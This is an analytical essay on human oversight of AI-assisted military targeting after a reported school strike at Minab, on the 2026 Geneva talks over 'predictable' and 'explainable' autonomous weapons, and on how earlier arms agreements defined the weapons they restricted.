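Some former officials blamed people rather than software. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported their view that analysts had missed public information about the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. That explains how the error got into the records, but not why the final review failed to catch it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) more convincingly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty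 intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

A person very probably made the final decision. Pentagon officials say commanders decide on every strike, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered this one. It is still unclear how long the last reviewer spent on the school and what the screen displayed. The Pentagon's inquiry could answer both questions, but the department had not published it by late October. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April.

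Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the American delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" less than a week after the strike and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have passed a test of good faith, and the reviewers of the Minab target might pass it too.

### How many seconds per review?

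An assessor can learn something about control without watching anybody work, by dividing the reviewers' time by the number of reviews:

seconds per review = (reviewers × hours in the shift × 3,600 × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ (recommendations × reviews needed for each)

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers on a 12-hour shift. They spend 60 per cent of it reviewing and the rest on briefings, handovers and meals, and two of them must check each recommendation. These staffing figures are invented, because no official ones are public, but the pace of targeting is not. A thousand targets in 24 hours means 500 per shift. According to an account reposted by TechYes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven, with language models added, lets the United States hit up to 5,000 targets a day, which means up to 2,500 per shift.

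| Recommendations per shift | Reviewers | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 518 seconds |
| 2,500 | 20 | 104 seconds |
| 2,500 | 5 | 26 seconds |

If a proper check takes half an hour, which is not much time to compare satellite images and find out who uses a building, the workload in the first row would require 70 reviewers and the second nearly 350. The figures are also optimistic, because they are based on reviewers approving every recommendation. If reviewers reject one in five, the headquarters needs 625 recommendations to get 500 targets, and the time per review in the first row falls to 415 seconds. When a unit has a quota of strikes, its reviewers therefore have less time for each recommendation the more of them they reject.

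The calculation would be unfair to a military that had done most of the work earlier. According to Albergotti, the Minab compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined, and reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. An assessor should also count the time spent on this earlier work. But a review from years ago can't establish who is in a building today, so the time for the final check still matters.

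The average time staff spend on each target can only prove that checks were inadequate. If the average is 26 seconds and the necessary check takes ten minutes, most targets did not get that check, however conscientious the staff were. An average of half an hour would not prove that staff did the check, because they may have spent the time on something else.

### What an assessor could measure

Time per decision is one of several indicators an assessor could take from logs, screens and staffing plans, but each can look good even when the operator has poor control.

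| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Whether a necessary check was possible | Whether the reviewer made the check |
| Share of recommendations rejected | Possible rubber-stamping, if the share is close to zero | Whether the reviewer rejected the right ones |
| Information shown | Whether the reviewer could test the machine's conclusion | Whether the information was current, and whether anyone read it |
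| Workload | Fatigue and divided attention | Boredom, which also makes people miss things |
| Power to stop | Whether the reviewer had a working control and the authority to use it | Whether he understood it, and what using it would cost him |

The rejection rate is the easiest of these to misread, because it doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewers reject 100. The rejection rate equals the error rate, but if the reviewers rejected at random, they caught only about ten of the errors and threw out about 90 good recommendations. A unit that knows inspectors are checking its rejection rate can also adjust its rejections to produce the figure they want.

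The information on the screen may all come from one source. A reviewer of the Minab target could have opened every field in the record and found them consistent, because they all depended on the same old classification. The reviewer would have needed something independent of the record, such as a recent photograph or a business listing.

The power to stop an attack has a similar weakness. The officer in the F-18 case could have aborted the missile in flight, but that was no use until he realised what it was going to hit. An organisation may also lack a rule for when to stop. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Without such a rule, a reviewer who wants to halt a campaign has to challenge his superiors on his own initiative.

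A better test is to plant errors, as Qazi and colleagues did with the doctors, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security routinely inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage for this purpose. An army could do the same in exercises, using the staff, software and pace it plans to use in war. If reviewers catch only two of 50 schools and hospitals planted among the targets, the review is failing even if they had plenty of time. Planting false targets during a real campaign would be dangerous, and crews in an exercise may be more alert than usual because they expect tricks. Even so, this test directly measures whether reviewers catch errors, which is the purpose of the review, while the five indicators are only proxies for that.

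### Do people do better without the machine?

Defenders of AI in targeting reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. Crootof (2026) cites an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had tracked the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the computer more.

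Human approval can also be the wrong safeguard. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each interception. Software could also have helped at Minab, and it would not have needed advanced AI to find a school on a map. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps will reduce errors.

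Well-designed automation can improve compliance with the law, so a rule that treated every automated step as a loss of control would be a mistake. But whether it does so in practice has to be tested, and the record so far is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found more civilian harm after AI was introduced and no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other things about the campaign may have changed at the same time, and the software has improved greatly since then, so this finding is weak evidence of what the best current systems could do.

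The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. If an army hits 100 targets a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, it makes two mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the army hit 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten mistakes. A faster campaign may end a war sooner, though the war in Iran was still going on nearly nine months later.

After Minab, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which now flags anomalies in the intelligence behind a target and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to deal with each flag. In the example of 2,500 recommendations and 20 reviewers, if Maven flagged one target in ten and one person spent half an hour on each flag, the flags would take up 125 of the 144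 hours available for review. That would leave about 15 seconds for each check of the remaining targets.

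## Setting a standard of predictability

If a reviewer has 15 seconds to check a target, whether the attack is lawful depends mostly on what the army learned about the system before using it. A rule can require the army to learn enough, but the drafter then has to define "enough". Delegates in Geneva used the words *reliable*, *predictable*, *explainable* and *traceable* for this, often in the same sentence, but a weapon can have some of these properties without the others.

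### Four words for different things

A drone that hunts enemy radars is reliable if it performs as specified, for instance by recognising 95 out of 100 radars of the listed types. It is predictable if its crew can foresee its actions and their effects in the place where they send it. It is explainable, or understandable, if people can say why it attacked one emitter and ignored another. It is traceable if investigators can later reconstruct what its sensor received and how the drone responded.

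An ordinary anti-personnel mine is reliable and its mechanism is easy to understand, but the soldier who lays it can't foresee who will step on it. By contrast, after thousands of trials, engineers may be able to forecast an image recogniser's behaviour fairly well without knowing which features of an image it relies on. Traceability helps only after the attack, and a munition that destroys itself loses its log unless it has already transmitted the data. A strict traceability rule might therefore require a communications link that some of these weapons lack.

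The first full treatment of the subject was *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for UNIDIR. He pointed out that people use "predictability" in two senses, a technical one (whether a system performs as well as it did in testing) and an operational one (whether anyone can foresee its individual actions). In his example, a drone that maps a network of tunnels may work perfectly every time, but its operators can't know which way it will turn because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Armies use autonomous systems partly to deal with situations they can't foresee, so some operational unpredictability is unavoidable even if nothing malfunctions.

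Holland Michel also treated understandability as depending on the person as well as the system. The engineer who built a weapon may understand it well, while a tired operator with two weeks' training does not. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes account of this. It requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

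At the September 2026 session, a speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions of all four terms, according to the United Nations transcript. The speaker defined reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to anticipate its behaviour "under foreseeable conditions of use". Both definitions are sensible, but the second leaves a gap. A weapon could count as predictable even if nobody knew what it would do in conditions its makers had not foreseen, which is when a crew most needs to know.

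### From the Red Cross ban to the September text

In 2021 the Red Cross asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It argued that such weapons would be indiscriminate, because users who can't foresee a weapon's effects can't confine them to military targets. The ban would apply to design as well as use, so it could stop a weapon before an army bought it. It would also outlaw a weapon with predictable effects that nobody could explain. However, the Red Cross wanted people to be able to explain the weapon's effects, which is easier than explaining its software. An army might meet this requirement by showing that a building's emissions matched the target profile, without knowing how the software made the match.

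The December 2025 rolling text of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had a narrower ban, which prohibited using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It dropped the requirement to explain anything and made a weapon's legality depend on where it was used, so the same drone could be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a town.

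Much of that wording restates existing law. Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects can't be limited as the protocol requires, and the proportionality rule depends on the civilian harm the attacker expects. A government could therefore accept the ban and say it changed nothing. The clause would still have been useful, because it states explicitly that a commander who can't tell what a weapon will do may not use it.

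The December text separately recommended that states ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. In the final week the chair changed this to ensuring that these things "can be understood", explaining that understanding itself was difficult to ensure (United Nations transcript, 3 September). The change makes the recommendation much easier to meet, because under the later wording a state might meet it by supplying a good manual, even if the crew never opened it.

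The adopted report keeps the later approach. According to the chair's summary, recorded by the United Nations, the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". Human Rights Watch says the report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design and development. The report keeps nothing from the part of the Red Cross proposal that would have applied before a weapon reached the battlefield. It does restrict systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but a government can meet that test by relying on its own assessment of what its weapons will do.

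The ICRC itself had put less emphasis on its ban by then. When it summarised its proposals in August 2026, it left out this ban and urged states to keep what was already in the draft.

### The last week of talks

The four terms had not always been in the text. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 some observers complained that the December version omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. The words later returned, and on 2 September Mexico welcomed the inclusion of predictability, explainability and traceability, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

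The next morning the chair circulated a revision without "explainable". Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted its removal. Panama was willing to drop the word but wanted to keep "predictable" and "traceable".

That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole sub-paragraph, although it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel agreed and objected especially to "traceable". Pakistan, Ireland, Austria and Belgium offered to look for softer wording, while Peru warned that it would ask for "explainable" back if others wanted to delete more terms. With about a day left, the chair put the sub-paragraph aside for further work. The text the group adopted included none of the four terms.

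The chair had acknowledged that some delegations thought these terms were not agreed in humanitarian law and not understood by everyone in the same way. Israel said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with the law. The United States similarly complained that several paragraphs did not make clear that the measures were meant to promote compliance.

They were right that the terms are new to this body of law. Military lawyers have worked for decades with older loose terms such as "feasible" but never with "explainable", and engineers disagree about what counts as an explanation. But that is a reason to define the terms, and the group had heard proposed definitions that same afternoon. Pakistan and Ireland were also open to the American request to tie the measures to compliance.

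Switzerland made the best argument for keeping predictability in the text. Its delegate asked how an army could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage, if it couldn't predict its weapons' effects. Pakistan argued similarly that nobody could ensure accountability without traceability. Explainability is harder to defend on these grounds, because a commander can use a weapon's record to estimate the likely harm without knowing why the weapon behaves as it does.

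The better argument for explainability is that it can reveal when a good record is misleading. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them, and the program learned to detect snow. Ten of 27 students with machine-learning training trusted it after seeing a sample of its results, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture it had used. A target recogniser could have a similar flaw, and tests at a single desert range might never expose it.

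### What a clean test record can prove

The December draft recommended testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, but gave no figure for how much testing to do. Statistics can show what conclusions a given amount of testing supports.

Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

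(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. This means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300 trials without a failure. It doesn't mean that the weapon fails 1 per cent of the time, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower.

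| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support, at 95% confidence | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | Below 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 8 years |

If the weapon fails once, the army needs about 473 trials instead of 300 to support the same claim of a failure rate below 1 per cent. It also can't repair the fault and count the other 299 trials as successes for the repaired weapon, because the repaired weapon may have new faults.

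Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the weapon could go wrong. If a drone passes 20 civilian emitters during a flight and has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 18 per cent. If the chance for each emitter is 1 in 10,000, the total is about 0.2 per cent. An army that sends out such drones every day has reason to want the lower rate, but would need eight years of trials to demonstrate it. In practice it would use simulations, which can run 30,000 trials overnight. The bound would then apply to the drone's performance in the simulator, and someone would still have to show that the simulator resembles real combat.

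### Why the bound can fail in the field

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve on a test range. If a program always responds the same way to the same input, running one scenario 300 times is little better than running it once. Flying past the same radar 300 times in the same weather is a slightly better test, but the result would still be much weaker evidence than the bound implies.

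The trials must also resemble the situations in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose testers spread 300 trials evenly over twelve kinds of civilian emitter and see no failures. They can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent for the whole mixture, but only below about 11 per cent for any one kind, because each kind had only 25 trials. If the army then sends the drone to a port where nearly every civilian emitter is a ship's navigation radar, only the 11 per cent claim applies.

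Mexico made this point to the group when it asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations transcript. It also accepted the Red Cross's suggestion that simulations be representative. Russia proposed simpler wording about simulations in "the expected operational environments". Russia's wording is a reasonable minimum, but armies often fight in places they didn't expect.

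Networks of the kind Sari discussed on EJIL: Talk! multiply the number of things to test. A network with ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight launchers has 400 possible combinations, so 300 trials can't cover each one even once.

An enemy who adapts causes a different problem, because the weapon no longer meets a random sample of situations. Suppose only one signal in 10,000 fools the drone, and the enemy discovers which one. He can broadcast it from an empty field to waste the army's munitions, or from the roof of a hospital to draw an attack there. The failure rate could then be close to 100 per cent, even though the original test results were accurate.

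The Pentagon's directive addresses this by requiring tests "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. This is useful because skilled people trying to fool a weapon will find faults that random trials miss. But if they find nothing after a month, the rule of three can't give a failure rate, because the result depends on how inventive they were, and the enemy may be more inventive or have more time.

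### Weapons that keep learning

Testing is simplest if engineers train a weapon and then freeze its software, because the army then uses the version it tested. If the manufacturer updates the software every two weeks, ten trials a day allow only 140 trials of each version. If all 140 succeed, that supports a failure rate below about 2 per cent. Results from earlier versions are still useful evidence, but engineers can't always tell whether a change intended to improve navigation has also affected how the weapon recognises targets. If the weapon learns during a mission, nobody can test the version that carries out the attack.

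The December draft had two provisions on this. One was the clause, dropped before adoption, against a weapon significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. The other recommended that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects it is expected to have.

The clause on mission parameters had a gap. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on one model of military radar, and during the flight the drone learns to attribute slightly different signals to that model. The area, duration and list of targets stay the same, so the drone has arguably changed none of its mission parameters. But it may now attack a weather radar that it would have ignored an hour earlier.

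The provision on reviews would have covered modifications to target recognition, but the United States said on 3 September that it could not accept the paragraph. Britain objected to the drafting because the paragraph concerned whether the *modification* complied with humanitarian law. The useful question is whether an army can still use the modified weapon lawfully. Brazil, which considered the paragraph "absolutely central", suggested returning to earlier American wording about substantial changes in the circumstances of lawful use. Acheson reports that some observers also wanted new training after modifications. They were right, because an operator who has learned the weaknesses of one version may trust the next version where it is unreliable.

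A stricter rule would forbid a weapon to change how it recognises or selects targets between its last test and the end of its mission, while letting it learn other things, such as how to fly in strong wind. Armies would object that an enemy can change its signals within days and that a weapon that can't adapt to them soon becomes useless. A possible compromise comes from medical regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers of medical software to seek advance approval of a plan that lists the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. An army could approve a list of permitted updates and require a fixed set of tests after each, with a full legal review for anything not on the list. This would be much quicker than a full review of every update, though it would still rule out learning to recognise new targets in mid-flight.

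### Is any weapon predictable?

Türkiye told the group that absolute predictability is "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". It added that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". This is true, since artillery shells scatter, missiles malfunction, and soldiers under fire do things their officers don't expect.

But the supporters of predictability had not asked for a guarantee. Pakistan said it was not seeking absolute predictability and was open to qualifiers. Türkiye asked for a word such as "reasonably" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". The two governments differed on this point only by an adverb, and it is a pity that the group dropped the word "predictable".

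The law doesn't require a commander to foresee the exact outcome of an attack. A gunner can't say where a particular shell will land, but he knows from many firings how widely shells of that type scatter. He can mark out the ground they might hit and decide whether the expected harm to civilians there is acceptable. He must keep the effects within limits, and he can do that with an imprecise weapon if he knows how imprecise it is.

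The comparison with artillery offers limited reassurance about autonomous weapons. Most shells that miss land fairly near the target, but a drone that mistakes one emitter for another may accurately hit a clinic eight kilometres away. The commander therefore has to consider everything in the search area that the drone might mistake for a target.

One way to do this is to start with the worst case. The commander asks what would happen if the drone attacked the wrong object, and whether the attack would still be lawful given that risk. Over an empty stretch of sea, the answer may be yes even if the drone's recogniser is mediocre. In a valley where a clinic has a radio mast, the commander needs good evidence that the drone can tell the mast from a radar, or must shrink the area to exclude the clinic. A rule could require tighter limits the less an army knows about its weapon's behaviour. The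 December ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit came close to such a rule without using the four disputed terms.

This approach still requires the commander to know what is in the area. If his records list a school as a military facility, as they reportedly did at Minab, he will leave the school out of his worst-case estimate, and no number of successful trials will correct the mistake.

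## How other arms agreements drew their lines

Governments that could not accept the words "predictable" or "traceable" in 2026 have agreed on definitions of several other weapons, and some of those definitions have lasted for decades. The definitions depend on what makers designed a weapon to do, on features an inspector can see, or on a number such as weight or range. Most agreements combine these tests.

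### Lasers and mines

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses. The ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several.

The negotiators of the blinding laser protocol could have chosen broader wording. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the Red Cross, recounts the talks in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The Red Cross had proposed to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, without mentioning intention. Several countries would accept a ban only if it named a type of weapon. Britain and France worried about soldiers whose lasers blinded someone by accident. The United States opposed any protocol until 1 September 1995, when the Pentagon came out against lasers "specifically designed to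 cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". The conference adopted almost the same wording six weeks later.

Two devices that were close to sale in 1995 show how the test works. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber", and its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The stated aim of the American Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on a rifle, was to jam and suppress optical equipment. According to Doswald-Beck, it could also blind people permanently at up to a kilometre. The leaflet is good evidence that Norinco's device meets the definition, though the company could have rewritten the leaflet without changing the laser. The American device arguably falls outside the definition, even though a soldier hit by either device could lose his sight.

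The protocol has no inspectors, so each government judges its own designs. Since the protocol was agreed, no army has openly adopted blinding as a method of warfare, which counts in its favour. But armies now have more reason to attack cameras and other sensors with lasers, and a laser built for that purpose falls outside the protocol's definition even if it is powerful enough to blind.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 also refers to design, defining an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Its negotiators dropped the word "primarily", which had come before "designed" in the CCW's own mine protocol a year earlier. Campaigners had feared that a government would give a mine a second purpose and call that the primary one.

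This purpose test is easier to check than the one for lasers because a mine's fuse is good evidence of its purpose. If a few kilograms of pressure set a mine off, its makers can hardly claim they built it for tanks. Deminers can also examine the mines they dig up. The main dispute is over vehicle mines with tripwires or very sensitive fuses, which a person can also set off. Some governments judge such a mine by how it functions, while others consider it outside the treaty because its makers meant it for vehicles.

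The Mine Ban Treaty contains a simple rule about human control. A Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier fires it by hand and illegal if a tripwire sets it off. The difference is visible, although a soldier can attach a tripwire in minutes. The treaty's definition also covers newer mines, because it doesn't mention any particular fuse. Russia's POM-3, which detects footsteps through the ground, plainly meets it, but Russia never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for defence against Russia, so a clearer definition would not have kept them in.

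### Counting and weighing submunitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 starts with a broad definition, covering weapons that release explosive submunitions "each weighing less than 20 kilograms", in the United Nations text of Article 2. It then excludes a weapon that has all of these characteristics:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
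- each can detect and engage a single target object, and its makers designed it to do so
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

A weapon must meet all five criteria to be exempt from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* gives the example of a weapon that has fewer than ten submunitions but is still banned because they are not designed to find a single target.

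Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search the ground for vehicles, meets the conditions. The American CBU-105 bomb also releases charges that find vehicles by themselves, but the convention bans it because it has 40 of them and each weighs less than four kilograms. Anyone who can take the two weapons apart can confirm the difference by weighing the charges inside.

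The negotiators could have used a performance figure instead. Some governments wanted to exempt submunitions if fewer than 1 per cent failed to explode. The makers of the Israeli M85 bomblet put its failure rate at roughly that level, but researchers who surveyed southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found that about 10 per cent had failed. Unlike the number of submunitions in a shell, a failure rate depends on the ground, the weather and who runs the tests.

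The exclusion also treats a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. The negotiators worried about explosions spread over a wide area and about duds that kill people years later, and a submunition that seeks out one vehicle reduces both dangers. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the same ability is the concern. Because the two agreements deal with different harms, a SMArt 155 fired at vehicles its crew hasn't identified could correctly be classed as a permitted alternative to a cluster bomb under the exclusion and as a lethal autonomous weapon under the September 2026 description.

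### Missiles: 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement between exporting countries that began in 1987. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres.

The range and payload thresholds in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) were a proxy for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes a history by Richard Speier that traces them to a Pentagon working group in 1983. A staff member at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. To set the range, the working group used a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles, and estimated how far a local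 planner would want to shoot.

MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) shows that even a limit based on two simple numbers, payload and range, needs detailed definitions. It defines range as the maximum distance a fully fuelled system can travel, regardless of operational restrictions, and tells governments to consider whether an owner could trade payload against range. A missile sold as carrying 400 kilograms for 350 kilometres might therefore be over the limit if it can carry 500 kilograms for 300. The MTCR handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* warns that a system's inherent capability may differ greatly from the manufacturer's specifications.

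The annex also shows how much a rule's coverage depends on whether it tests for purpose or capability, the choice that divided delegates in Geneva. It counts equipment as "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use, but any memory circuit made to military specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system. A drone's camera that also works on a tractor would not meet the narrower definition, while many of the parts in an electronics shop might meet the broader one. The annex uses "capable of" for complete missiles and "specially designed" for the factories that make them.

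Each government applies the rules to its own exports, and the regime has no penalties. Countries have also built missiles close to the line. Janes, a defence publisher, gives the original air-launched BrahMos, an Indian-Russian missile, a range of 290 kilometres. After India joined the regime in 2016, the makers extended the range, which Janes estimates at 450 to 500 kilometres for the newer version.

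The regime slowed some programmes. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* credits it with helping to end the Condor II missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. But Iran and North Korea, both outside the regime, became missile suppliers. The 500-kilogram payload threshold also became a weaker proxy in 1993, when members extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons. These can weigh much less, so exporters had to judge what a buyer intended as well as what a missile could carry.

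Large drones caused a different problem, because many exceed the regime's limits but are not plausible nuclear delivery systems. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, the American official Christopher Ford called the regime "gravely out of date" for many of them. Changing the annex takes a consensus of all 35 members, so the United States left the numbers in it alone and changed how it applied them to drones. In 2020 it moved drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour out of the strictest category. In September 2025 it decided to review drone exports as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia.

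### Computers that outgrew their limits

Computing speed has been a much worse basis for a fixed limit than missile range, which means the same today as it did in 1987. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because armed forces can use these computers to design weapons. It measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second.

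The limits below come from three documents by GAO, Congress's audit office: *Export Controls* (2000), *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), by GAO official Westin, and *Export Controls* (2002). The table omits some changes made in 1999 and early 2000.

| Date of change | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for possible military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
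| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Presidents changed the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, but it was sometimes lower than what buyers could build. In May 1999 a government advisory committee reported that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit of August 2000 was 40 per cent of that. A country that couldn't buy one fast machine could buy many slower ones without a licence and link them.

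The controls kept some value despite clusters. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, and a Pentagon analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single powerful machine. The government also made the opposite mistake of raising a limit too early. It justified the January 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. When GAO checked in May, only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Officials had relied on information from the industry, which had asked for the change.

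By then the limit had also become a poorer measure of military danger. According to Westin, computers below the 85,000 MTOPS limit could run all but four of the 194 militarily significant applications in a 1998 study. Experts in government and industry considered MTOPS outdated, partly because it ignored clustering, but officials still had to use it for some purposes because Congress had written it into law. This made the unit harder to change than the number.

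The notification rule seems to have worked better. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government of sales above a lower threshold, even when they didn't need a licence. By September 2000 the government had received 3,764 notifications and asked for licence applications in 204 cases, of which 165 did not lead to an approved licence. The lower threshold let officials look at the buyer before deciding whether a sale mattered. In 2001 the government set both thresholds at 85,000 and lost most of this early warning.

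The Clinton administration also proposed to drop most hardware controls and control sensitive military software instead. Westin noted that nobody had yet identified or developed the software controls. Limits on the computation used to train AI models face some of the same difficulties, though they apply to the total amount rather than to a machine's speed.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a test of intention. On this record, such a test looks like the weakest choice, because a maker can misstate its intentions, but the convention is the best counterexample. In the copy published by the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, it defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A chemical doesn't have to be on any list to count as a weapon, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26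 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

Chlorine shows why the negotiators avoided relying on a list. Waterworks worldwide use it, so no government could ban it. But attackers have also used it as a weapon in Iraq and Syria. EUNPDC, a European research consortium, lists lorries filled with a toxic agent in the Iraqi campaign and barrel bombs in the Syrian one among the ways attackers have delivered chemical weapons. The general purpose criterion allows chlorine for water treatment but counts it as a weapon when it is put in a bomb.

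The convention also requires that the types and quantities of a chemical fit the permitted purpose, as a check on stated intentions. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes this as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent. Suppose a town's waterworks uses 40 kilograms of chlorine a day. A store of 1.2 tonnes would last a month, which is unremarkable. A store of 200 tonnes would last more than 13 years, and the manager would have to explain why the waterworks needed so much.

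The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can inspect industrial sites as well as military ones, according to the United Nations. The OPCW uses lists of chemicals to decide what companies must declare and where inspectors should go, and its members can update them. They added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England. Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the convention's general purpose criterion, which applies to toxic chemicals whether or not they are listed.

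Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and it and Russia rejected the OPCW's findings. States also disagreed for years about whether police could use knockout gases, since law enforcement is a permitted purpose. The convention's definition of a chemical weapon has survived these disputes, and by 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspection is probably only part of the reason. Modern armies also have limited use for poison gas, because troops can wear masks and the wind can change, and this makes a ban easier to keep.

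### Why autonomy is harder to define

Autonomy depends largely on software, which an inspector can't usefully measure. Two drones may have the same engine, camera and warhead, while only one needs an operator to approve its target. Even if an army lets an inspector read the code, it can load another version afterwards. Most armies would refuse anyway, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises targets could learn to fool it. Mines and cluster munitions are easier to inspect because the feature that makes them illegal is usually visible when someone takes them apart.

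A numerical limit would have to apply to a quantity that tracks the danger. Negotiators can set limits on flight hours or square kilometres, and these usefully restrict how an army uses a weapon, but they don't show whether the weapon selects its own targets. A limit on processing speed would be worse, because an ordinary phone chip can recognise a tank, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also cover much of the world's consumer electronics.

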